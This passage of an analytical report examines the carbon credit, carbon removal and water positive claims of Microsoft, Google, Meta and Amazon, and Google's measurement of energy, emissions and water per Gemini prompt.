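Tang and colleagues used synthetic controls in 14 countries, according to a summary by iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre. They estimated that companies and individuals had used 127 million credits from projects whose real reductions came to about 35 million tonnes.

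These evaluations cover many of the same projects, West and Guizar-Coutiño co-authored the Swinfield paper, and all the methods rely on choosing controls. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Still, the estimates range from about a sixteenth to about a quarter of a tonne per credit, all far below one tonne.

### Stoves, wind farms and waste gases

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, did the same for many kinds of credits. They searched nearly 65,000 papers for studies that compared projects with a credible alternative, and found 14, covering 2,346 carbon projects. Those projects and others like them had issued 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits to date. The researchers estimated that 812 million of these did not represent real reductions.

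| Project type | Share of credits judged real |
| --- | --- |
| Destroying HFC-23, a potent waste gas | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another potent gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% |

Where the underlying studies found no statistically significant effect, Probst and colleagues recorded zero, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. They also left out the risk of fire and double counting, and including these would lower the figures.

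The problems with carbon credits differ by project type. Chinese wind farms earned most of their money from selling electricity, so credits probably didn't determine whether they were built. In a study of 187 Indian households, researchers gave 96, chosen at random, a more efficient cookstove and detected no fall in firewood use; 40% of the recipients also kept using their old stove. Factories have no commercial reason to destroy waste gas without credits, so additionality is strong for these projects, but some factories produced more waste gas when they could earn credits for destroying it.

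American forest owners could earn credits if their land held more carbon than the regional average. Owners who already felled few trees collected credits without changing anything.

None of these researchers traced the credits behind Google's and Microsoft's former claims to be carbon neutral. A careful buyer could have bought much better credits than average, but would have needed evidence beyond the registry's paperwork to do so.

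Legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles argue that auditors don't fill that gap. In a reply to Verra, which reddmonitor reprints in *Caveat emptor*, they write that third-party auditing can't guarantee the quality of credits and cite research on bias among auditors. Verra responded that West's result "has been discredited" and that Kariba involved a bad actor rather than a simple failure of auditing. Yet Verra's own review traced Kariba's excess credits to the baseline, which auditors are supposed to examine.

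For new forest projects, Verra now has outside data providers set the baseline from deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, instead of letting developers choose their own reference areas. Swinfield and colleagues call this a substantial improvement but remain concerned that the baseline is a forecast. They would rather measure unprotected forests afterwards and base credits on the results.

### Removing carbon dioxide

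Carbon removal avoids some of these problems. A company that pumps carbon dioxide underground can meter how much it injects. But the removal methods on the market differ greatly in how well they can be measured and how long the carbon stays stored.

| Method | How it works | How developers measure it | Likely storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree planting | Trees store carbon in wood and roots | Sample plots and satellite images | Decades, barring fire or felling |
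| Improved forest management | Owners fell less or later | The same, against expected felling | Decades, with the same risks |
| Soil carbon | Farmers plough less or grow cover crops | Soil cores and models | Years to decades |
| Biochar | Heating plant waste without air makes a stable charcoal | Weight and laboratory tests | Mostly centuries |
| Bioenergy with carbon capture | A plant burns or ferments biomass and stores the carbon dioxide underground | Meters, minus supply-chain emissions | Thousands of years |
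| Rock weathering | Crushed rock on fields reacts with carbon dioxide in rainwater | Soil and water chemistry, plus models | Thousands of years |
| Direct air capture | Machines filter carbon dioxide from the air for storage underground | Meters, minus emissions from the energy used | Thousands of years |

Durable carbon storage can be hard to measure. Rock weathering leaves carbon dissolved in rivers and the sea, where it should stay for a very long time, but nobody can measure the stored amount directly. Soil carbon is easier to measure but less durable, because a farmer can release it by ploughing. A company that emits carbon dioxide from a diesel generator and stores the same amount in a young forest has exchanged an emission that lasts for centuries for storage that depends on the forest's next owner and the weather. The buffer pool is meant to cover such losses, but Probst and colleagues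 cite research that found Californian forest projects contributed too little to it.

Carbon removal claims also depend on counterfactuals. Some land would have grown back into forest without a planting scheme. A pulp mill that captures carbon dioxide from waste wood it already burns is removing carbon, as long as it doesn't fell more trees to earn credits. Additionality is most convincing for direct air capture, because storing the gas earns money only if a government or a credit buyer pays for it. If both pay, the buyer can claim only part of the benefit.

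A registry stops two companies from retiring the same credit, but others may still count the same tonne. A country that hosts a forest project usually counts the forest's carbon towards its national target. A food company might count soil carbon on its suppliers' farms in its scope 3 figures, while the farmers sell credits for the same soil to a technology company. The host country can agree to add the tonne back to its emissions accounts when a foreign buyer claims it, but most voluntary deals don't require this. Whether double claiming matters depends on what the company claims. If the country would otherwise have cut emissions elsewhere to meet its target, the company's purchase may only have replaced those cuts.

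### What Microsoft has bought

Microsoft has by far the largest removal portfolio of the four. Microsoft's *Updating our Carbon Removal Portfolio* (2026) reports that the company has contracted over 78 Mt of removal across more than 60 projects since June 2023. According to ESG Today's *Microsoft Doubles Carbon Removal Agreements to 45 Million Tonnes in 2025* (2026), in 2025 the company contracted twice as much as in 2024 and nine times as much as in 2023.

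Microsoft expects the 29 projects in its 2025 total to contribute more than 45 Mt "over the next three decades". ESG Dive described the 45 Mt as removal that Microsoft contributed to during its 2025 fiscal year, but that is the amount under contract. Spread evenly over thirty years, it comes to 1.5 Mt a year, or about 7% of Microsoft's current annual emissions.

Bioenergy with carbon capture and tree planting make up most of Microsoft's portfolio. One planting deal, with Rubicon Carbon, is for up to 18 million tons. Another, with Chestnut Carbon, is for 7 million tons over 25 years, according to the Salata Institute's *Microsoft’s Climate Strategy and Its Carbon Removal Deal with Chestnut Carbon*, or an average of 280,000 tons a year. Microsoft buys only small amounts of rock weathering and direct air capture, to test them. In fiscal 2025 it also began long-term purchases of improved forest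 management, one of the project types for which Probst and colleagues found no proven benefit in the United States. Newer methodologies should help because they compare each project with similar forests afterwards.

Microsoft says it often signs contracts before a project reaches a registry, so that the developer can raise finance and hire staff. This is a good reason to buy so far ahead, because a removal plant whose builders needed the contract is more clearly additional than a forest that was never in danger. The drawback is that a contract for unbuilt projects has no registry entry to check yet.

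Neither the removal chapter of Microsoft's 2026 report nor the tables in its data sheet give a total for tonnes delivered or retired. Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* (April 2026) reported that much of what the company had bought was still undelivered. CDR.fyi, a data platform, put Microsoft's contracted volume at 36.4 Mt, according to S&P Global. This is less than half of Microsoft's own figure, probably because the platform concentrates on long-lasting removal and leaves out most forest projects.

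### A pause, or a slower pace

In April 2026 Microsoft seemed to stop buying carbon removal. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) reported that staff had phoned developers to say purchases were on hold, and in one case gave financial reasons. Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) reported that at least three developers heard that contracts under negotiation were being shelved.

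Nakagawa replied that the programme "has not ended" and that Microsoft might adjust its pace or volume. In May the company signed a deal with BioCirc for credits from five biogas projects, which TechCrunch confirmed with the supplier in *Microsoft’s carbon-removal plans aren’t dead after all* (2026). The deal covers 650,000 tons, according to Parameter. In July Nakagawa again played down the reports of a pause, according to Trellis. Microsoft seems to have slowed down and not wanted to call it a pause.

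A slowdown in Microsoft's purchases would affect the whole industry. ESG Dive, citing CDR.fyi, reported that the company accounts for over three-quarters of disclosed contracted removals, and TechCrunch put its share above 90%. Changemakr Asia's *The math behind Microsoft’s plan to pause carbon removal purchases* raises another possibility, that Microsoft already holds enough credits for its 2030 goal. Whether it does depends mostly on its emissions in 2030 and on how much of the 78 Mt is delivered by then.

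### Google, Meta and Amazon

The other three have bought much less. Google and Meta helped found Frontier, a group of companies that commits money in advance to long-lasting removal. According to S&P Global, Frontier is the second-largest buyer on CDR.fyi's list, with about 1.8 Mt among all its members. That would cover about a tenth of Alphabet's annual emissions.

The companies also buy carbon credits on their own. In 2024, Google agreed to buy 100,000 tonnes of direct air capture from the start-up Holocene, and Meta agreed to buy up to 3.9 million forest credits through 2038 from a fund manager owned by the Brazilian bank BTG Pactual. Amazon agreed in 2023 to buy 250,000 tonnes of direct air capture over ten years. These are individual deals, so they understate each company's total purchases. But Amazon's deal averages 25,000 tonnes a year, compared with a footprint of 80.9 million tonnes.

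The 50,000 tonnes of removal credits that Meta used for its 2024 neutrality claim came to about 0.6% of its whole footprint.

### What a carbon-negative year would have to show

Microsoft's target years are fiscal years, so its 2030 target year begins in July 2029. If the company cuts its emissions as planned, it will have about 6 Mt left to remove that year.

The 78 Mt under contract gives a rough idea of supply. Microsoft's engineered projects usually run for 10 to 15 years and its natural ones for more than 20. If the whole portfolio arrived evenly over 15 to 25 years, it would deliver about 3 to 5 Mt a year. This is a high estimate for 2030, because young trees absorb little carbon and some of the capture plants haven't been built yet.

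| Microsoft's emissions in 2030 | Removal needed (Mt) | Share that 3.1–5.2 Mt would cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As planned, with scope 3 halved | Just over 6 | 50–85% |
| Same as fiscal 2025 | More than 20.3 | 15–26% |
| Same as fiscal 2025, electricity at grid average | More than 29.6 | 10–18% |

Microsoft could close the gap for one year by saving all the credits delivered from 2026 onwards and retiring them in 2030. It might then have 16 to 26 Mt, which could be enough to cancel emissions for a year like 2025. It would be carbon negative in 2030 but far from it in 2031. The Microsoft data sheet defines the goal as removing the remaining emissions and doesn't specify when the removal must happen. A credible claim would therefore have to give the year each tonne was removed from the air, and count credits saved from earlier years separately.

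Microsoft's claim would also have to rest on tonnes of carbon dioxide that project developers have already stored, outside auditors have verified and Microsoft has retired in its own name. Contracts for future removal and credits for avoided emissions wouldn't count. Microsoft would need to publish a list of the projects, with the method, expected storage time and baseline for each, so that researchers could repeat the kind of comparison that West and Swinfield made. The company would also have to promise to replace any carbon that escapes from forests and soils, including long after 2030.

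Finally, Microsoft would have to show that it had counted each tonne of carbon removal only once, because a tonne that cancels emissions from 2030 can't also cancel emissions from 1995. The company says it signed each project for "one (or more)" of its carbon goals, and it also intends to remove its historical emissions by 2050.

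## Water records and the claim to be water positive

A water positive claim subtracts the water credited to conservation and restoration projects from the water a company uses, just as a carbon negative claim subtracts carbon credits from emissions. Microsoft says it was water positive for the first time in the year to June 2025. Whether it was depends a good deal on what counts as using water and what counts as restoring it, and both terms are less precise than they sound.

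### Where a data centre's water goes

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and evaporating water is a cheap way to remove that heat. Amazon's data centres pass hot outside air through a wet, sponge-like material, where evaporation cools the air by five to ten degrees before it reaches the servers. Amazon wets the material only when the outside air is hotter than about 85°F (29°C), so air alone cools its data centres roughly 90% of the time.

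*Inside Microsoft's two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* (Priest and Solomon, 2026) explains that traditional cooling towers evaporate water all year round. Most of Microsoft's own data centres work more like Amazon's. They need water for less than 5% of the year in Dublin, about 10% in Virginia and up to 40% in Phoenix. Microsoft's latest design for AI servers pumps liquid past the chips in a sealed loop and evaporates no water.

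Withdrawal is all the water a site takes in. Consumption is the part the site doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates, and discharge is the rest, which usually goes to a municipal treatment plant. Google withdrew 14.7 billion US gallons in 2025, discharged 3.8 billion and consumed 10.9 billion, according to the schedules that Ernst & Young reviewed. Microsoft reports in megalitres (ML), which are millions of litres. A billion US gallons is about 3,785 ML.

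Using less water on site tends to take more electricity. Amazon says that chillers, which work like large air conditioners, typically need 25% to 35% more power, often on hot afternoons when the grid is already under strain. The same trade-off seems to appear when companies are compared. Google's data centres use 9% more electricity than their computing equipment needs, according to Brandt, while Microsoft reports 17% for its own. But Google consumed about 0.94 litres of water per kilowatt-hour (kWh) used in 2025, compared with 0.22 for Microsoft. The companies build in different climates, so cooling methods may not explain all of this fourfold difference. Still, a company can improve its carbon figures by evaporating more water, or its water figures by using more electricity.

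### How an irrigation project earns credit

Companies measure the water they give back in "volumetric water benefits". Meta's *Our approach to water restoration* (2026) defines these as the volume of water, over a given time, that results from a project that improves the flow of water or eases a water problem a community shares. Meta and others calculate the volume with a method called Volumetric Water Benefit Accounting, now in version 2.0. For most projects that save water, the company that paid gets credit for the estimated amount people would have used without the project, minus the amount they used with it.

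One of Meta's largest water projects replaces flood irrigation on farms on the Colorado River Indian Reservation in Arizona. With funding from Meta, a company called N-Drip is installing equipment that delivers water slowly to the soil, and a pilot cut water use by 30% to 52%. In 2025 Meta credited its data centre in Mesa, near Phoenix, with 649 million gallons from this project, more than a fifth of all the water it says it restored that year.

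Cutting water use doesn't necessarily leave more water in the river, however. Suppose a farm floods its fields with 100 units of river water. Its crops use 50, another 10 evaporate from wet soil, and 40 drain back to the river or sink into the aquifer below. Then the farm switches to drip irrigation and needs only 60 units.

| | Flooding | Drip | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taken from the river | 100 | 60 | −40 |
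| Used by crops | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Evaporated from soil | 10 | 3 | −7 |
| Drained back to river or aquifer | 40 | 7 | −33 |
| Lost to the basin | 60 | 53 | −7 |

If the company claims the reduction in withdrawal, it gets credit for 40 units, although the basin has gained only 7. Hydrologists call this the paradox of irrigation efficiency. The basin ends up worse off if the farmer uses the 40 spare units to irrigate another field, because it then loses about 88 units a year instead of 60.

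These numbers are invented, and a real project could do much better. If the drainage used to run into a salty lake or the sea, nearly all 40 units may be a real saving. The stretch of river between the farm's intake and its drain also gains all 40 units, which matters a lot to fish in a dry summer. But a sponsor would need to know where the drainage went, and a meter on the farm's intake doesn't measure that.

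Leak repair has a similar problem, since water that escapes from a buried pipe may end up in the aquifer the city pumps from. Microsoft pays for leak detection around Phoenix and in Nevada. Meta pays for it in New Mexico and credits the Mesa data centre with 226 million gallons a year. Additionality matters here as well, because utilities repair leaks for their own reasons, and a company's funding saves no extra water if the utility was about to repair the same pipe.

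Some credits have little to do with adding water to a river. Meta pays for tanks and plumbing for Navajo families without running water, and counts the groundwater they receive as restored. The volume is tiny, and the project may do more good per gallon than anything else on Meta's list, but it takes water out of the ground. Meta also credits itself with 37 million gallons a year for planting 70,000 trees on burned land in California. The trees should reduce erosion and slow the run-off, but growing trees use water, so the rivers downstream could end up with less.

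### The same water, three scores

According to Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026), its projects replenished about 7.7 billion gallons of water in 2025, or 78% of its freshwater consumption. This implies freshwater consumption of about 9.9 billion gallons, a billion less than Google's total water consumption. The other billion gallons presumably came from sources such as treated wastewater.

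| Replenished | Share of freshwater consumption | Share of all consumption | Share of withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, 2025: 7.7 billion gallons | 78% | 71% | 52% |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2025: 14,279 ML (3.8 billion gallons) | No figure | 175% | 108% |

Each of these denominators is defensible. Consumption is the water that the local basin loses. Withdrawal is closer to the demand that a data centre puts on the town's pipes and treatment plant, and it also counts discharged water, which may return dirtier or further downstream. Leaving out treated wastewater rewards a company for sparing drinking water, but evaporating that wastewater still leaves a river with less water if the treatment plant would otherwise have released it there.

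Google aims to replenish 120% of the water it consumes by 2030. At last year's volumes, that would take about 11.8 billion gallons, only 81% of what it withdrew. Microsoft made its target harder to meet by basing it on withdrawal instead of consumption. In fiscal 2024, it replenished 6,656 ML, nearly as much as the 6,693 ML it consumed but only 57% of what it withdrew.

Amazon says its data centres withdrew about 2.5 billion gallons in 2025. It seems to measure its 75% score against withdrawal, as Microsoft does, which would mean it returned about 1.9 billion gallons.

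Meta instead promises to restore 200% of the water it consumes in regions of high water stress and 100% in regions of medium stress, and sets no target where stress is low. (Water stress compares the demands of people and nature with the fresh water available, and takes quality into account.) Under these targets, a company that consumed 100 million gallons in each kind of region would have to restore 300 million, as much as it consumed. If its low-stress sites consumed 300 million gallons, it would still have to restore only 300 million, or 60% of its total consumption. If its high-stress sites consumed 300 million and the others 100 million each, it would have to restore 700 million, or 140%.

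Meta also promises to restore more water than it consumes across its owned operations, so meeting the regional targets alone wouldn't be enough for a company with mostly low-stress sites. Giving more weight to dry places is reasonable, but it makes Meta's progress hard to compare with other companies'. Meta's pledge also leaves out the data centres it leases, while Microsoft's includes them.

Growth in water consumption may matter more than any of these choices. Google's consumption rose 34% in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Google expects its 165 current projects to replenish more than 19 billion gallons a year by 2030, compared with the 10.9 billion it consumed in 2025. If consumption kept growing at 34% a year, it would pass 19 billion gallons in 2027.

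### Microsoft's first surplus

Microsoft credited itself with 14,279 ML in fiscal 2025 and withdrew 13,266 ML. The surplus is 1,013 ML, or 7.6% of the water withdrawn, so the claim would fail if the company had undercounted its withdrawals by more than that.

Microsoft takes its withdrawal figures from utility bills at its largest sites and estimates them elsewhere from floor area, electricity use and the type of cooling. When it restated its earlier water totals, it didn't print the old ones beside the new, so readers can't tell from the fact sheet how large the corrections were. If Microsoft finds more unreported water next year, it wouldn't take a very large amount to erase the fiscal 2025 surplus.

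Most of Microsoft's sites have no discharge meters, so the company estimates how much water they consume. For an office without a meter, it assumes that 10% of the water is consumed unless there is landscaping to irrigate. For data centres, it works from measures of cooling efficiency. These estimates make the consumption total rather uncertain, and therefore the 175% score too. But a claim measured against withdrawal doesn't use the consumption total, which is a good argument for Microsoft's choice of withdrawal as the denominator.

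The replenishment figure is probably the less reliable of the two. Unnamed third parties calculated it, and Deloitte's review did not cover it. If it is 7.1% too high, there is no surplus, and the irrigation example gives some idea of how much a credited volume can differ from what a river gains. A claim about consumption would be much safer, because the credits could be overstated by more than 40% and still cover the 8,170 ML Microsoft consumed. Microsoft deserves some credit for choosing the claim that is harder to meet.

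Staying water positive will be harder than becoming water positive. Microsoft's withdrawals have nearly doubled in five years, and another doubling would bring them to about 26,000 ML in fiscal 2030, the year the pledge falls due. Its replenishment has grown faster, and more than doubled in the last year, but the benefits of replenishment projects are temporary. Meta estimates that they last about ten years for projects that restore natural features and up to about twenty for pipes and other infrastructure. Microsoft's contracted projects should yield more than 133,000 ML over their lifetimes. Spread over ten years, that is about 13,300 ML a year, almost exactly what the company withdraws now.

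### Where the water went back

Microsoft's fact sheet lists water and electricity use at 29 data-centre locations, and the water that projects returned near each of them in fiscal 2025. Projects returned water near seven of the locations.

| Location | Electricity (million MWh) | Withdrawn (ML) | Replenished (ML) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 0.95 | 981 | 2,675 |
| Querétaro, Mexico | 0.01 | 19 | 1,119 |
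| San Antonio, Texas | 1.44 | 420 | 922 |
| Quincy, Washington | 1.38 | 1,292 | 833 |
| Madrid, Spain | 0.02 | 15 | 515 |
| Des Moines, Iowa | 2.15 | 264 | 122 |
| Cheyenne, Wyoming | 1.09 | 188 | 61 |
| Boydton, Virginia | 3.11 | 362 | 0 |
| Ashburn, Virginia | 0.83 | 239 | 0 |
| 20 other locations | 4.94 | 937 | 0 |
| All 29 | 15.93 | 4,717 | 6,247 |

Together, these locations had 132% of their withdrawals replenished, but the surplus comes from four of them. Phoenix received 2.7 times as much water as Microsoft's data centres there withdrew, and Querétaro received nearly 60 times as much. Microsoft uses more electricity in Boydton than at any other location in the table, but Boydton has received no replenished water. If each location could count replenished water only up to the amount it withdrew, the total would fall from 6,247 ML to 2,451 ML, or 52% of withdrawals.

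This comparison is a little harsh on Microsoft. The table covers only the data centres it owns, so some of the extra water in Phoenix may make up for leased buildings nearby. Three-quarters of the water Microsoft withdraws in Quincy, and 79% in San Antonio, is recycled or otherwise undrinkable. Microsoft also says that some of its locations don't need replenishment or wouldn't benefit from it. That is reasonable for a wet place with a small data centre, where there are better uses for the money. But Microsoft lists Boydton and Ashburn among its priority locations, which it chose for their water stress and its dependence on water there. It expects replenishment projects near both to deliver by fiscal 2030.

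The table also leaves out most of the water. The 29 locations account for 36% of Microsoft's withdrawals, 43% of its electricity and 44% of the replenishment. Leased data centres, offices and laboratories withdrew nearly all of the remaining 8,549 ML. Coverage is best in the United States, while the listed locations account for only 14% of withdrawals in Asia and 6% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The fact sheet also gives no location for the other 8,032 ML of replenished water, which is eight times the surplus that the whole claim depends on.

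### Why one river can't make up for another

Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere within about a year, so a tonne removed in Brazil cools the planet as much as a tonne removed in Virginia. Water, however, stays in its basin until it evaporates or reaches the sea. The 1,119 ML credited to Querétaro may be very welcome there, but none of it will reach the river that supplies Boydton, so a combined total for the two places doesn't show the effect on either water supply.

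Tyler Farrow, standards manager at the Alliance for Water Stewardship, objected more broadly in an interview for SourceMaterial's *Amazon strategised about keeping water use secret* (2025) that replenishment "doesn't necessarily nullify the water footprints of your own operations", and that it is misleading to call operations water positive or water neutral. This applies even within a basin, because a restored wetland fifty kilometres upstream doesn't refill the well next to a data centre.

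The companies report annual totals, so water restored in a wet month can offset water used in a dry one. Evaporative cooling needs most of its water on the hottest days, when many rivers are low, while a restored wetland may deliver most of its benefit after the spring snowmelt. Annual matching of electricity has a similar timing problem. Some water projects try to shift supply between seasons. In Hermiston, Oregon, Amazon is helping to pay for a project that takes water from the Columbia River during high winter flows and stores it in an aquifer for the dry months.

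Water use matters most where water is already scarce. Half of Microsoft's withdrawals in fiscal 2025 came from areas of high or extremely high water stress. Google reports that 87% of its freshwater withdrawal comes from sources at low or medium risk of depletion, which leaves 13% from sources at high risk. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run data centres in some of the driest parts of the world and are building many more, according to SourceMaterial's *Big Tech’s data centre push will take water* (2025).

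The companies have largely accepted the argument, at least in how they describe their plans. In the same report that announces the surplus, Microsoft concedes that "replenishing global volumes is not enough" and says it will work towards replenishing more than it withdraws in each priority region. Meta set its targets by river basin from the start, following a 2021 guide from the World Resources Institute and other environmental groups. Google promised in June 2026 to replenish more water than it consumes "at our sites" by 2030. Quartz (2026) took this to mean its data centres, but it is less clear whether the promise applies to each data centre or to all of them combined. Google's 120% target is explicitly an average across its offices and data centres.

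Local targets also depend on how large an area counts as local. Meta requires a hydrological connection between a project and the source of the water a data centre uses. For Mesa, it counts projects in Arizona, New Mexico and Wyoming. Water that Wyoming ranchers leave in the Green River flows into the Colorado, and canals carry Colorado River water to central Arizona. But there are many other users along the way, and any of them with a right to the water can take it. Mesa and a second site at Eagle Mountain, Utah, received 86% of the water Meta restored in 2025. Meta publishes the volume, partner and data centre for every project, which makes its list much easier to check than Microsoft's total.

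### The water at the power station

None of the company totals so far includes the water that power stations use to make a data centre's electricity. Coal, gas and nuclear plants boil water to drive turbines and usually evaporate more to cool the steam. Reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose water from their surfaces. Wind turbines and solar panels use almost no water.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres in the United States had consumed about 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023, and that the power stations supplying them had consumed about 800 billion, or roughly 4.5 litres per kWh. Estimates of power stations' water consumption depend heavily on how much reservoir evaporation researchers attribute to hydroelectric power, since reservoirs also store drinking water and control floods. Excluding reservoir evaporation would make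 the figure much lower.

Microsoft used 20.9 million MWh of electricity in North America in fiscal 2025. At the laboratory's average water use per kWh, generating it would have consumed about 94,000 ML, more than six times the water the company replenished worldwide. Even if the true figure were much lower, counting it would turn Microsoft's 1,013 ML surplus into a deficit. Spread over all the electricity the company used, that surplus is only 0.03 litres per kWh, less than a hundredth of the laboratory's average.

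Microsoft could answer that it has contracts for wind and solar power to match its electricity use. This argument uses the market-based method again, which works less well for water than for carbon. A solar farm in Texas may displace a gas plant somewhere, but if the data centre is in Virginia, the plants that serve it still evaporate water from Virginia's rivers.

Sealed cooling systems make this omission more important. Amazon estimates that chillers need 25% to 35% more electricity, so a data centre that stops evaporating water on site may cause more evaporation at a power station. The company's reported water use would fall even if that happened. Sealed cooling could still reduce total water use if the extra power comes from wind or solar plants, and publishing both the on-site and power-station figures would show whether it did.

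### What Amazon decided not to publish

An internal Amazon memo, which SourceMaterial and the *Guardian* reported on in October 2025, shows one company weighing that choice. Staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, circulated the memo in 2022, a month before AWS announced its water positive pledge. They projected that AWS data centres would use 7.7 billion gallons of water a year by 2030 and planned to cut this to 4.9 billion through efficiency.

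Amazon staff considered including the water used to generate electricity, which they called secondary use, but decided against it. They wrote that including it would have doubled the size and budget of the campaign, and that neither customers nor journalists were paying attention to it. They also advised against publishing water volumes unless regulators required it or the lack of data hurt the programme, because they considered disclosure "a one-way door". One of the hostile headlines they imagined was "Amazon hides its water consumption".

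Shaolei Ren, who studies the water use of computing at the University of California, Riverside, told SourceMaterial that environmental scientists normally count both the water data centres use directly and the water used to generate their electricity. The memo's estimate of this secondary use seems low compared with Lawrence Berkeley's. If secondary use only doubled the total, power stations would use about as much water as the data centres, but the laboratory estimates that they use twelve times as much. AWS may have arrived at the lower figure by treating its wind and solar contracts as using no water.

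Amazon called the memo obsolete and said it misrepresented the company's current strategy. It also pointed out that other companies leave out secondary use, and Microsoft, Google and Meta do all exclude it from their water totals. Amazon has since disclosed at least some of its water use. It reports 2.5 billion gallons for its data centres in 2025, about a third of what the memo projected for 2030, so keeping its water use secret may have harmed the company more than publishing it would have.

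The memo is more damaging on additionality. AWS planned to spend $109 million on replenishment projects, which the staff called "offsets". They expected that AWS would have spent about half of the money anyway, either to meet regulations or to secure water for its own operations. Amazon replied that its replenishment spending is voluntary. If the staff were right, a good share of the credited water would have been replenished without any pledge. The accounting method would not necessarily show this, because its baseline is what would have happened without the project. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether the project would have happened without the pledge.

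Nathan Wangusi, a former water sustainability manager at Amazon, went further and accused the company of helping create methods that obscure its footprint. Amazon has helped fund work by the World Resources Institute, the Nature Conservancy and the consultancy LimnoTech on a common way to quantify restoration projects. All three organisations told SourceMaterial that Amazon had no undue influence on their methods, and Amazon described such funding as standard practice. LimnoTech also measures the benefits of Meta's projects each year, and the Nature Conservancy carries out some of those projects, as well as wetland projects for Microsoft. Few other organisations have the expertise, so the overlap isn't proof of wrongdoing, but the people who check the volumes often have a stake in the method.

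AWS staff also estimated the water used further up Amazon's supply chain, mostly to irrigate cotton for its clothing brands and vegetables for its grocery business. They put it at about 90% of the company's total water footprint and recommended against a target, partly because the rest of Amazon would then have to follow. SourceMaterial reported that Amazon itself withdrew 10.5 billion gallons in 2021, while other news outlets covering the memo reported 105 billion, so the total is unclear. Amazon publishes its suppliers' carbon emissions but has never published the equivalent figure for water.

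## Measurements of single AI models, and developers with no published accounts

Amazon's footprint includes delivery vans, Microsoft's includes game consoles, and data centres that run AI also run email and video. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) reports that almost no technology company lists AI separately in its reports, according to Eric Masanet, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who is trying to estimate AI's emissions indirectly. This matters most for the claim that AI does the climate more good than harm, because the company accounts don't show how much of the harm comes from AI.

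Measurements of a single model or prompt fill part of that gap. They also let customers compare products, which company totals can't do. But calculating a total from prompt measurements requires the number of prompts and the average use per prompt, and companies rarely publish either.

### Google's median prompt

The most detailed measurement from a large provider is by Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), all twelve of whom work at Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, they measured the energy used to answer text prompts in the Gemini app in May 2025. They identified every model behind the app, including the small ones that sort and rank requests, and the machines each one ran on. They measured power use at the machines' power supplies for a day or longer, added the data centres' overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts.

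| Part of the system | Energy for the median prompt (Wh) |
| --- | --- |
| AI chips at work | 0.14 |
| Processors and memory of the host computers | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

That is less energy than a 100-watt television uses in nine seconds. By counting only the chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of its data centres, Google could have published a figure of 0.10 Wh, which is closer to what laboratory benchmarks measure. The wider boundary is the study's greatest strength, though it still leaves out training, data storage, the internet connection and the user's own device.

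Elsworth and colleagues put the median prompt's emissions at 0.03 g of CO2e and its water consumption at 0.26 millilitres (mL), about five drops.

The emissions figure is market-based, so Google's clean-power contracts reduce it. Readers can recalculate it without the contracts using Google's 2024 emission factors, which the study gives as 94 g per kWh with them and 345 g without. The study also adds about 0.010 g, mostly for making the chips and host computers, spread over the hardware's use.

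*Location-based emissions = 0.00024 kWh × 345 g + 0.010 g = 0.093 g*

Alphabet's accounts for 2025 provide a check on that factor. Dividing its scope 2 emissions by the 43.6 million MWh it used gives about 348 g per kWh using location-based emissions and 65 g using market-based emissions.

| Emission factor | Electricity (g) | Hardware (g) | Total (g) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market-based, 2024 (Google's choice) | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
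| Market-based, 2025 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Location-based, 2024 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.093 |
| Location-based, 2025 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.093 |

The location-based figure is 2.8 times the published one. The market-based figure would fall by about a fifth using the next year's factor, even if the same machines did the same work on the same grids. Both factors are company-wide averages, so the true figure for Gemini could be higher or lower, depending on where Google runs it.

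The contracts have less effect on the study's other headline result, a 44-fold fall in emissions per prompt in a year. By the location-based method the fall would still be about 35-fold, because most of it comes from a 33-fold fall in energy use per prompt.

The water figure covers only what Google's data centres evaporate. At Lawrence Berkeley's average of 4.5 litres per kWh, power stations would add about 1.1 mL, bringing the total to roughly 1.3 mL. That is five times the published figure, though still only a quarter of a teaspoon. Elsworth and colleagues compare their figure of five drops with an earlier estimate of up to 50 mL, but that estimate, by a team that included Shaolei Ren, also counts water used at power stations.

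### Why a median can't give a total

The choice of a median matters more than either of these adjustments. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and published the average for the model that served the prompt halfway through all prompts in that order. It did not rank individual prompts by their energy use.

Suppose an app receives 100 prompts. A small model answers 60 of them at 0.2 Wh each, a medium one answers 30 at 0.5 Wh, and a large one that works through long problems answers 10 at 5 Wh. The median by Google's method is 0.2 Wh, but the app has used 77 Wh, or 0.77 Wh per prompt. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would miss about three-quarters of the energy. The median would stay at 0.2 Wh even if the large model used ten times as much energy per prompt.

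Elsworth and colleagues defend the median, arguing that a few very heavy prompts can swing the mean from day to day, so the mean doesn't describe a typical user. The median is a fair measure for a reader who wants to know the impact of an ordinary Gemini prompt. But the heavy prompts matter most for judging the effect of the whole service, and the study gives neither the mean nor the number of prompts.

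The method may also exaggerate improvement. If Google moves the typical user from a large model to a small one, the median drops regardless of how much energy heavier uses consume. The study attributes a 23-fold fall in energy to better models, and lists training smaller models to imitate larger ones among the techniques.

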